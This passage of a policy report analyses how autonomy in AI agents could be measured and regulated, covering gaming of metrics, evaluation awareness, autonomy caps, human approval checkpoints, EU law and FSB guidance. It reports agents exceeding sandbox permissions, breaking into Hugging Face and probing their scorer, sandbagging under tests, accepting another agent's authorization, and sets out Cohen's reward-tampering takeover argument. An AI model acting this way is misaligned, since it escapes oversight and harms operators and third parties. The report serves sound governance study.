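Even a perfect probe of the model would miss an agent made up of several services. At the theater, the goal persisted because of the scheduler outside the model.

### Scoring the office assistant

To compare the measures, suppose the office assistant runs on Claude Opus 4.5. It handles 400 invoices a month, each taking five steps and less than a minute, for a total of 2,000 steps. The table gives its scores when a clerk releases every payment and after the manager switches off the confirmation.

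| Measure | Clerk releases payments | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| User's role | Level 4, approver | Level 5, observer |
| Code inspection: human input | Middle | Higher |
| Task length: 50% time horizon | Nearly 5 hours | Nearly 5 hours |
| Records: interventions per step | 0.2 | 0 |
| Records: run length | Under a minute | Under a minute |
| Activations: goal persistence | Unknown | Unknown, probably the same |

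The user's role, the human input setting and the intervention rate reflect the manager's change, but the time horizon doesn't, because she did not change the model. The run length hardly changes either, and by that measure the assistant looks much less autonomous than a programming agent that works for 40 minutes on code that someone then reviews.

The scores that do change still depend on what the examiner looks at. The vendor's code contains both settings, so an examiner needs the firm's own configuration to know which one is active. An examiner who realized that customers could switch off approval might certify the product at Level 5 from the start. That rating would accurately describe what the product permits, but not how most firms use it if most leave approval on.

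The assistant would probably get middle ratings on the other code attributes, since it has a fixed set of tools, a protected environment, a step limit and a log. One of its tools can empty a bank account, but the taxonomy rates that tool the same as one that fetches web pages.

A rule therefore has to specify which kind of autonomy it means. Permitted autonomy is the natural choice for a license that a company needs before selling a system, because there are no records of use yet. For duties that apply later, a regulator could use records of actual autonomy. Measuring ability helps show what might happen if someone loosened the system's permissions. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs only a simple approval to start earning money for itself. It poses much the same risk as an agent that needs no approval, even though its autonomy level is lower.

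Actual autonomy can also exceed permitted autonomy. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents had no permission to reach the internet or each other, but many did both. An inspector who read only the test's configuration would have rated the test as isolated.

### What happens once a measure has legal consequences

A company whose costs depend on a score has a reason to lower the score in the cheapest way, which may not make the system less autonomous. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law.

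Developers could game the scoring in Cihon and colleagues' pilot, which was designed for research, not enforcement. A system gets the higher rating for the organization of its agents if the code sets no limit on their exchanges, and the middle rating if it sets a limit greater than one. A developer could therefore lower the rating by setting a limit of one million. The other measures have similar weaknesses. A company could add an approval button that nobody takes seriously, or divide a long run into many short ones. It could also train a model until the probes gave low scores, without checking whether the model had become less persistent.

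Some developers would respond by changing their designs rather than evading the rules. Interface hopes that stricter liability for Level 5 agents would lead developers to prefer Level 3 or 4 agents with real control points, such as user approval for financial transactions. Cihon and colleagues' taxonomy treats missing logs as a sign of higher autonomy, so a company could not improve its rating by keeping no records.

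A regulator could make evasion harder by comparing measures that a company would have to manipulate in different ways. If a company claims that people approve its agent's payments, the log should contain some rejections, and the approvals should take long enough for someone to have read the request. Short runs that always resume from the same notes would suggest that the company had divided up one long run. These checks take more work than looking up a single number, and the regulator would need access to the company's records.

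### When a model recognizes a test

The model may also behave differently because it recognizes that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can affect a score even if the company is honest. Boddy and Joseph cite experiments in which AI systems sandbagged, or deliberately did worse than they could. A model may instead try harder to please an examiner than a customer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to work out how OpenAI's scorer would judge them, so at least some models pay close attention to the test itself.

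Suppose the office assistant asks a person before changing a supplier's bank details in 95% of cases that it takes for tests, and in 60% of all others. It recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real cases for tests. The examiner will find that it asks 88% of the time, but at the firm it will ask only 63.5% of the time. The error can be written as:

test result − real behavior = (share of tests recognized − share of real cases mistaken for tests) × difference in behavior

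In this case, the error is (80% − 10%) × 35 percentage points, or 24.5 points. More tests of the same kind would not reduce it, because the error is systematic. An examiner could make the tests more like ordinary work, for instance by altering a few details in real invoices, so that the model recognized fewer tests. The developer could also train the model to behave the same way in both situations, but the examiner would then have to verify this with tests that the model might recognize.

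Boddy and Joseph argue that probes are more robust against deception because they read activations instead of answers. This would help if a model hid its persistence in its answers but not in its activations. It would help less if recognizing a test made the model temporarily less persistent, since the probe's reading would be accurate only for that period.

Measures of ability are the most affected when a model notices it is being tested, since they depend on how it performs for an examiner. An inspector can check permissions without this worry, because a spending limit at the bank is the same whether or not the model knows about a test. Records of real use avoid the artificial setting, but they are available only after the system has started acting. In the office assistant's case, the first revealing entry could be the payment to the fraudster.

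## Should the law cap autonomy combined with generality?

A law that capped autonomy alone would restrict self-driving cars, warehouse robots and many other systems that do only one job. Proposals for a cap therefore usually target autonomy combined with generality, and often with high skill as well. Supporters think either property is manageable without the other. A chess program may play a move that nobody predicted, but it can only play chess, so an examiner knows what to test. A general chatbot can handle subjects its makers never trained it for, but a person still has to act on its answers. A system that is both general and autonomous may act on its own in a field where nobody has tested it.

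### Aguirre's risk tiers

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, turns this idea into a scheme of licenses, liability and outright limits. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. He classifies systems by three properties. A system is strong in:

- autonomy, if it can do tasks of many steps or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so;
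- generality, if it has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and can learn new ones;
- intelligence, if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

The requirements increase with the number of properties in which a system is strong.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
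| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, a permanent kill switch and other safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Ban | Ban |

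A safety case is a developer's documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level. Compute is the amount of calculation behind a system. Aguirre counts it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. He would cap the total compute behind any output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The first cap is about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By his figures, the second equals roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working on one system.

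Only the compute caps are formally bans, and governments could lift them by international agreement. A system in RT-3 needs approval, but Aguirre doubts that anyone can currently guarantee that such a system is under control. According to the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, nobody should build one until someone can guarantee this. The licensing requirement would therefore work as a ban for now.

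Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would start with liability. Anyone who created or operated a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the companies responsible for a system would be liable and would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct. Because it can be difficult to decide which systems strict liability covers, Aguirre would make developers prove that theirs are exempt. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing an agency or accredited auditor that its system qualifies for a "safe harbor" because it is weak, narrow, passive, reliably safe or well below the compute caps.

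The safe harbor for narrow systems partly depends on intent, because it covers systems with a limited range of tasks that they are "specifically designed and trained for". The safe harbor for passive systems depends instead on how far a system could act without a person "even under modest modification", which an examiner can investigate without knowing anyone's plans.

### Long-term planning agents

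Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, would ban sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main example is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a score that measures how well the agent is doing.

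Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author and a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the danger in a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy's podcast. A sufficiently advanced agent would be very good at obtaining reward. People can withhold the reward or switch the agent off, so it would get more by stopping them. Once it controlled the source of its reward, it could set the reward to the maximum, and its main remaining incentive would be to reduce the chance of anyone interfering. Since that chance never reaches zero, the agent would always have a reason to use more resources to lower it.

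This argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world and acts rationally when uncertain. It also assumes that the agent considers it possible that tampering with its reward would benefit it, that it can test this at little loss to itself, and that a takeover is possible. Cohen doesn't claim that companies are likely to build agents that meet all these conditions, and he accepts that some long-term planners could be harmless or even very good for people. He is concerned that nobody knows how to build those reliably. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to work out how their scorer evaluated them, but that is far less than seizing permanent control of a reward.

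Safety tests can't establish that a sufficiently capable agent is safe. To find out whether it would escape, the examiner has to give it an opportunity. The agent may take a real opportunity, or it may recognize a fake one and behave well until someone releases it. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) also describes this dilemma. Cohen adds that years of successful tests on agents that were fooled would provide no evidence about the first agent that wasn't. A regulator could allow for the errors that evaluation awareness causes in ordinary tests, but not for even one irreversible escape.

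The dilemma doesn't apply to agents too weak to escape, so the ban needs a threshold that a regulator can apply without testing for escape. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might be. They would also control access to those resources and, according to the paper's abstract, require reporting. In the interview, Cohen called compute a crude measure and left the number open, suggesting a limit of 10 to the "20 something" FLOP, or maybe "30 something". He would exempt systems that only imitate people, because he expects even very good imitators to act much like people.

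A ban on algorithms "designed" to plan would cover an agent that a laboratory trains for long-term goals, but not the theater clerk's scheduler, which pursued a goal even though she designed no planning algorithm. The controls on resources would apply regardless of design, but a few small services would never use enough resources to trigger them.

### Systems with less agency

Bengio and colleagues want developers to build intelligent systems without agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and a program that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts express their uncertainty as probabilities. The system would learn to explain what people do rather than to imitate or please them. Scientists could use it for research, including on how to build more advanced AI safely.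 It could also serve as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers the possibility that an AI system could become an agent by accident. Even a system that only makes predictions can influence the world, for instance if its election forecast changes how people vote. The paper therefore proposes having the system predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on anything. It also proposes keeping the training objective separate from real-world results and avoiding persistent recurrence, inside or outside the model. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper was not convinced, arguing that a powerful enough system would form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could work like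 persistent goals.

Customers could also undo some of these precautions. Suppose the theater asks a Scientist AI which action is most likely to fill the hall, and a scheduler passes each answer to the execution service and feeds back the result. The scheduler has added recurrence from outside, so the whole system pursues a goal even though the Scientist AI still has none of its own.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose a cap that does not mention generality. All four of them worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They sort systems by how much of a program the model controls:

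1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and with what inputs.
4. The model decides what to do next and whether to continue.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They say developers should avoid building systems at the fifth level, which they define as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", because such systems could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control.

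Mitchell and colleagues argue mainly that errors matter more as people give up control. A mistake in a chatbot's answer is a wrong sentence, but the same mistake in an agent can make it choose the wrong tool and then take a series of wrong actions. Aguirre points out that if each of 20 steps is 97% reliable, the whole task succeeds only about half the time. Mitchell and colleagues reached their conclusion by reviewing research, marketing, surveys and case studies, and sorting the claimed benefits and risks according to the values they affect. Their review supports the view that autonomy can make errors worse, but it doesn't show how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

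The reach of a rule against the fifth level would also depend heavily on how "constraints" was interpreted. On a strict reading, the rule would forbid most of the applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected, because those applications could run any code the model wrote. If running the code in an isolated environment counted as a constraint, the rule would allow many of them, but OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be in an isolated environment.

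### Four systems under a combined cap

Aguirre's tiers give clear results for some products and much less clear ones for others.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | RT-1, or RT-2 if it drives at expert level |
| Expert-level chatbot without tools | Weak, unless easy changes count | Strong | RT-2, or RT-3 if they do |
| Expert-level coding agent | Strong | Probably strong | RT-3 |
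| Narrow services joined by a scheduler | Strong | Depends on the services | From RT-1 to RT-3 |

The self-driving car is the easy case. Aguirre would leave it under the substantial regulation that already applies to cars, without the stricter liability.

A coding agent that can write and run any program has a very wide scope, because software can keep accounts, send emails and control machines. But its vendor may have trained it mainly to write software and could call it narrow, which makes it harder to classify. If a regulator accepted that description, the cap would exempt one of the most general kinds of agent on the market.

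Aguirre's examples show how much the chatbot's tier depends on skill. He lists GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1. An expert-level successor with the same chat window would be strong in both generality and skill.

For the fourth system, suppose the theater's planner knows only about selling tickets. Each of the four services is then narrow, and none runs by itself. The scheduler makes the combined system autonomous, but that system still only sells tickets, so it stays below the cap while giving away half the revenue. Then the theater connects services for bookkeeping, ordering drinks, scheduling staff and applying for grants. After a dozen additions, the system does most of the office's work, although nobody built or bought a general system. Each product stays below the cap on its own, and if Drexler is right that services could together cover almost any task, this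 process has no obvious stopping point.

Measuring the joined system solves part of the problem. An examiner would see immediately that it acts without a person, but its generality would be more debatable. Aguirre's definition requires the ability to learn new tasks, which a fixed set of narrow services lacks despite its wide scope. The set could meet that requirement if one of its services could find and connect others.

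Even with the right measurement, some duties would have nobody to perform them. RT-3 requires official approval before training, but the joined system has no training run of its own. The clerk would be the natural person to write a safety case, but she doesn't know she has assembled a system. Joint liability would give a victim more companies to sue only if the safe harbors applied to the whole system. Otherwise each vendor could claim a safe harbor by truthfully saying that its own service was narrow.

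Aguirre's compute cap handles joined systems better than his tiers do. He would count every computation that could have changed an output, including the training of each model involved, and stop counting where a person significantly changed the input. Imagine four services whose models each took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If a clerk rewrites the text as it passes between them, each service stays under the cap. If a scheduler passes the text along unchanged, the training behind an output that depends on all four models totals 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which exceeds the cap. The count therefore depends on whether a person is involved, although it doesn't measure autonomy directly.

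But narrow services need far less compute than this. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, so even thousands of services that size would remain well below the cap. A group of general agents might also stay below the speed limit. Aguirre estimates that a GPT-4-class model needs about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text at human speed. At the upper figure, the 1,200 agents on the message board in July 2026 would together have used about an eighth of the permitted rate. This estimate is rough because newer models may need much more or less.

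### Adding autonomy after the sale

A customer can turn a general chatbot into an agent with very little code. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the fourth level with two lines of code that keep running the next step as long as the model's output indicates that the program should continue. A cap that applied only to products as sold would not cover this change.

Aguirre anticipates the problem by counting a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it so. This closes the gap but also changes what the cap covers. GPT-4 counted as passive under his test even though programmers could already run it in a loop, presumably because it did badly at long tasks. The best models since then do much better at such tasks, so almost any expert-level chatbot would count as autonomous from the day its maker released it. The cap would then apply to skilled general models as a class, although it was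 framed as a limit on a combination of properties.

Aguirre partly concedes this, noting that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. He also hopes developers will be able to prove properties of a system mathematically, for example that a person can always shut it down. At present, such proofs work only for short programs and simple properties.

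The alternative is to apply the cap to whoever adds the loop. That would be fair to the chatbot's maker, but many people who add loops have never heard of such a rule. A legislator could divide the duty by requiring companies that host models to detect and license long automated runs, and requiring their customers to declare what they connect to the models. This division would not work for models that customers download and run themselves.

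### Arbitrary limits, foreign rivals and lost products

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, argues that limits such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP are arbitrary and have no scientific basis. He also argues that training compute is a poor guide to agents that do much of their reasoning while they run. The compute they use while running is also hard to count, because agents can store results for later, different parties can run copies of the same agent without knowing about each other, and agents may interact "possibly by chance". He would instead regulate how long agents act by themselves.

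Aguirre's method of counting would include stored results of any age, but a regulator would need records from every company that had contributed to them. He accepts that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, but defends using it because people can measure it. An arbitrary numerical limit is also clearer than a phrase like "expert level", because a developer can tell in advance whether a system will exceed it.

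The compute limit would soon become outdated, however. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, after three years developers could match a 10²⁷ FLOP system with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He concedes that a compute limit would not be useful for long at that rate. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would restrict more and more ordinary hardware.

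A national cap could also help foreign competitors or move development abroad. Aguirre therefore wants the United States and China to conclude that superintelligence is against their interests, and then to negotiate a treaty that sets up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States would pause first and could resume if other countries didn't follow. Cohen proposes either treaties or restrictions on other countries' access to the necessary hardware. These answers are plausible for giant training runs, which need scarce chips, but they do little about a foreign company that sells a more autonomous version of an ordinary office assistant.

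The loss of useful products is harder to estimate. Cohen admits that a ban would stop some safe agents, and says research could narrow the boundary but not soon enough to justify waiting. Mitchell and colleagues recognize that more autonomous assistants could help people more, for example by guiding a blind person on a busy staircase. Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little, since narrow systems already outperform people at many tasks and scientists can use them as tools. His argument is more convincing for protein research than for office work, where customers often buy an agent so that nobody has to supervise it.

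Cohen has also designed a less autonomous agent. It works in a sealed room with one person and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it has no incentive to influence anything outside. He acknowledges that this would be inconvenient for businesses that need an agent to interact with the world constantly.

Boddy and Joseph would cap agency instead of autonomy, with lower limits in sensitive fields and an absolute ceiling above which development or deployment would have to stop. In critical infrastructure, for example, they would let an agent be persistent, to make it reliable, but not very independent. This could rule out fewer useful products than a single cap, if their untested method of measuring agency works.

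### What a regulator would need to observe

Existing law uses compute more cautiously. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and faces additional obligations, but not a ban. In the United States, the AI Agent Accountability Act of 2026 would impose liability for hacking but would not cap autonomy or generality. The court order Florida requested against OpenAI, which would stop new models that lack approved safeguards, is closer to the injunctions Aguirre wants judges to be able to issue.

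To enforce compute caps, a regulator would need to know how much computation went into training a system and how fast it runs. Aguirre would build the necessary checks into AI chips, which only a few companies can make. A chip could require new permission after a certain number of operations, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Its reply to a signed message could also show roughly where it is. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the sender, because the signal cannot travel faster than light.

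An examiner could test whether a system is passive by giving a programmer two days to turn it into an agent and seeing how much it could then do alone. To judge its generality, the examiner would need to know which tasks the developer had trained it for, and then try others. Neither test would show whether the system's answers go to a person or to a scheduler. To apply a cap on autonomy combined with generality, a regulator would also need the system's permissions and records of human approval.

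For joined systems, the regulator would need a list of the services each customer had connected and the programs that pass information between them. At the theater, each of the four vendors could report a customer account, but only the clerk could report the scheduler.

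## When should a human have to approve an action?

A human approval rule is less strict than a cap. It would let a company run a system however general or skilled it is, as long as a person approves each consequential action before the system takes it. The firm with the office assistant worked this way at first, when a clerk released each payment. A law requiring that approval would have barred the manager from switching it off, whatever the vendor's manual called the product.

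### How a human checkpoint works

The checkpoint sits in the agent loop between the model's output and the action. Suppose the model produces an order to pay $8,200 to a paper supplier. The scaffold compares the order with a list of triggers and, if one matches, holds the order and asks the clerk to approve it. If she approves, the scaffold makes the payment. If she refuses, it reports the refusal to the model, which may then try something else.

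A developer could instead instruct the model to ask before paying, but the model might not follow the instruction. A check in the scaffold doesn't depend on the model's compliance, and a check at the bank works even if someone replaces the scaffold. Such an external check also works for accidental agents. For example, the theater's execution service refused a ticket price under $10 although nobody there knew that a scheduler had sent the request.

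The clerk's ability to catch a mistake depends on what she sees. On the day of the fraud, a request to pay $8,200 for a certain invoice would have looked right, because the supplier, the invoice and the amount were all genuine. She needed to see that the account number had changed that morning and that the change came from an email. The scaffold should take these facts directly from the payment order and the database, since a summary written by the model could repeat the model's mistake.

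If the clerk doesn't answer, the payment can stay blocked, expire after a set time or go ahead. Letting it go ahead turns her approval into a veto, and every payment awaiting her answer goes through while she is on vacation. The rule also has to specify who may answer. During the Hugging Face attack, one paused agent accepted a go-ahead from another agent as authorization.

The log should record the proposed action, what the clerk saw, who answered and when, and what the system then did. Without a record of what the system did, nobody could tell whether an approval for one account number had been used for a payment to another. The June consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), guidance for banks and other financial firms, went further and suggested recording an agent's reasoning at each autonomous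 decision and the tools and data it used, partly to show whether the agent was acting outside its task.

### Which actions are consequential?

A rule-maker could define a consequential action in several ways, and each would have stopped the office assistant at a different point.

| Trigger | What it would stop | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The action is irreversible | The payment, if the bank cannot recall it | The database change that redirected the payment |
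| It involves more than $5,000 | The $8,200 payment | Two payments of $4,100 |
| It affects a third party | The payment, and every email to a supplier | Damage to the firm's own files |
| It gives the system new permissions | The connection to the bank account | Harmful use of permissions the system already has |
| It is on a fixed list | Whatever the list names | Whatever its authors did not think of |

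Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would save human attention for mistakes that nobody can fix later. Few actions would probably need approval, judging by Anthropic's data on tool calls. But whether a mistake can be fixed often depends on how soon someone notices it. The firm could have corrected the account number in seconds before the payment, but correcting it afterwards would have been useless.

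A money threshold is the easiest trigger to program and check. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggested requiring human approval, or approval by two people, for transactions above a certain value, especially when they involve customers' funds. Splitting a large payment into smaller ones could avoid a per-payment threshold, so the threshold should also count the total paid to the same recipient over a day or a week. Money thresholds don't cover harm that can't be measured in money, such as a rejected job application.

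Whether an action needs human approval should depend partly on how it affects other people. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss propose human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions that affect essential interests such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Limiting the higher standard to essential interests is important because almost everything an AI office assistant sends out affects somebody.

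The trigger for new permissions is the closest to a rule about autonomy, because it applies when a system is about to become able to do more without a person. The draft guidance would also require approval for steps outside the scope that people first gave an agent. In the office assistant's case, though, the manager herself added the bank connection and removed the clerk's click. Asking her to approve her own decision would have accomplished little, so changes that reduce oversight should need a second person's approval.

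A fixed list of actions that require approval gives developers the most certainty, but it can miss consequential actions. The theater's manager had in effect written such a list, which required her approval for prices under $10 but not for vouchers, so the system issued vouchers. A company could let the model decide whether an unlisted action is consequential, but that would rely on the same judgment the checkpoint is supposed to check.

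A workable rule would probably combine a short list of actions, a cumulative money limit and a requirement that a second person approve any new permission. Software can apply all three without interpreting anyone's purpose. A broader test based on effects could guide the people who write the list.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly requires that people be *able* to intervene. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

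Article 14 requires approval before an action only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems and requires oversight commensurate with a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A provider of hiring software that sends rejections by itself therefore has to do more than one whose software only drafts them.

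The Act leaves the details to technical standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that any standard implementing Article 14 must address the gap in oversight when a system carries out many steps by itself. The European standards bodies were still drafting the standard in early 2026 and aimed to finish by the end of the year. The paper also warns that reinforcement learning may produce systems that evade oversight. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and requests for approval slow it down, the agent may learn to prefer steps that need no approval.

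### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring human approval. It restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, except where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

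Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an employee's click does not necessarily stop a decision from being "solely" automated under Article 22. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 concerned a German credit agency that calculated scores automatically. Banks used these scores to decide on loans. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, even though the bank formally decides on the loan.

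If the freight company's office manager approves the assistant's 12 interview invitations without looking at the other 78 applications, a court could well find that the assistant made the decision.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final guidance on October 15, 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes its 12 practices as voluntary and adaptable to a firm's size and risk exposure. In one case study in the guidance, a large life insurer's tests showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

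Under the tenth practice, the intensity of human oversight should depend on how important and risky a use is, and on the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek account of the final text. The developer's intentions are not on this list. CNA reports that the final version says more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk cases and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

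A more autonomous system doesn't necessarily need more approvals under this approach. The June draft recommended that a human approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with health insurance claims. For very autonomous systems such as agents, it described "human-in-command" oversight, in which people decide how much autonomy to allow, set limits and manage the overall effects. It combined this with human approval of high-risk actions. A bank that followed the draft could therefore let an agent sort thousands of transactions by itself but require a person's approval before it moved a customer's money.

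The draft also advised firms to adapt their human resources controls to AI agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The final version drops this advice and tells firms to recognize that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. CNA's report doesn't specifically explain this change, but it says the Financial Stability Board strengthened its advice on agents in response to feedback, growing interest from firms and agents' distinct risks.

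The new wording suggests why the comparison was a bad guide to oversight. A manager checks a new employee's work less often as the employee proves reliable, partly because someone who has handled a thousand invoices well will probably recognize a strange one, but an agent with the same record may not. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning from the final report that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they get new tools or prompts. An agent's good record with one set of permissions is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another.

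Foveal Risk Advisory, a consultancy, objected during the consultation that the draft treated oversight entirely as a matter of how an institution monitors its own agents. It wanted guidance on what happens when an agent's action affects a customer's payment rights. The draft did suggest letting customers appeal AI-enabled loan denials, but an appeal helps less when a customer's money has already gone to a stranger. Approval triggers that each bank sets for itself may also reflect the bank's losses better than the customer's.

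### Do people catch the errors?

All these rules assume that a person who reviews a machine's proposal will often notice when it is wrong, but experiments on automation bias give reasons to doubt this. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flight task. All the students could read the instruments, and some also had a computer aid that monitored them and was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

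An AI's wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group gave an incorrect rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

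Harmful requests will also be rare, which makes them harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures resembling airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A clerk who has approved 99 good payments is in a similar position, although payment orders differ from baggage scans and the clerk can phone a supplier to check.

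A second reviewer helps less than they would if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. If each independently missed 30% of harmful actions, both would miss only 9%, but they see the same proposal and might make the same mistake, especially if each relies on the other. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training and instructions do not prevent it. This weakens the case for the part of Article 14 that relies on people remaining aware of the bias.

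Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued more broadly that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and someone to blame when the algorithms fail. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts using the algorithm.

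Green's argument is strongest against officials who cite a human reviewer as proof that a system is safe, but it doesn't show that checkpoints are useless. A clerk who catches 70% of fraudulent payments is still useful, provided that the firm doesn't connect a less reliable agent because it expects her to catch the errors. His demand for evidence could also apply to private firms, which could test their reviewers before relying on them.

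### More actions than reviewers

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 that agents often work too fast and do too much for humans to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He added that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

Simple arithmetic shows where the limit lies:

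reviewers needed = agents × actions per hour × share flagged × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose a company runs 100 agents that each take 60 actions an hour. If the checkpoint flags 2% of those 6,000 actions and each review takes one minute, the reviews add up to 120 minutes of work every hour. That takes two people working without a pause.

| Share flagged | Reviews per hour | Reviewers at 1 minute each | Reviewers at 10 minutes each |
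|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 2 | 20 |
| 10% | 600 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 50 | 500 |
| 100% | 6,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

Two reviewers would not be enough in practice even for the top row, because requests arrive unevenly and a team with no spare time can never clear a backlog. Three reviewers would each be busy two-thirds of the time. The last column is more realistic for the payments that matter most, because a reviewer can read an account number in a minute but can't phone the supplier about it in that time.

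If reviewers see 120 flagged actions an hour, one in a hundred is harmful, and the reviewers miss 30% of the harmful ones, about three harmful actions will get through in an eight-hour day. Flagging more actions might catch harm that the trigger had missed, but harmful actions would be rarer among those the reviewers see, and the reviewers would have less time for each. A company under pressure to keep its agents working is then likely to shorten the reviews or drop them.

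Painter's point therefore counts against requiring approval for every action, but much less against requiring it for a few kinds of action. In a small firm with one assistant and 400 invoices a month, a clerk who spends a minute approving each invoice needs less than seven hours a month. For a company with thousands of fast agents, even a 2% trigger may be too broad.

### When every step looks harmless

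A reviewer who considers actions one at a time can approve every part of a harmful plan. Imagine that a clinic's assistant makes three requests on different days:

1. It asks to copy the patient list into a shared folder so that it can prepare appointment reminders. The receptionist approves.
2. It asks to let anyone with the link open the folder, because an outside printer needs a poster that is stored there. The office manager approves.
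3. It asks to email the link to the printer. The receptionist approves, since the printer is expecting a poster.

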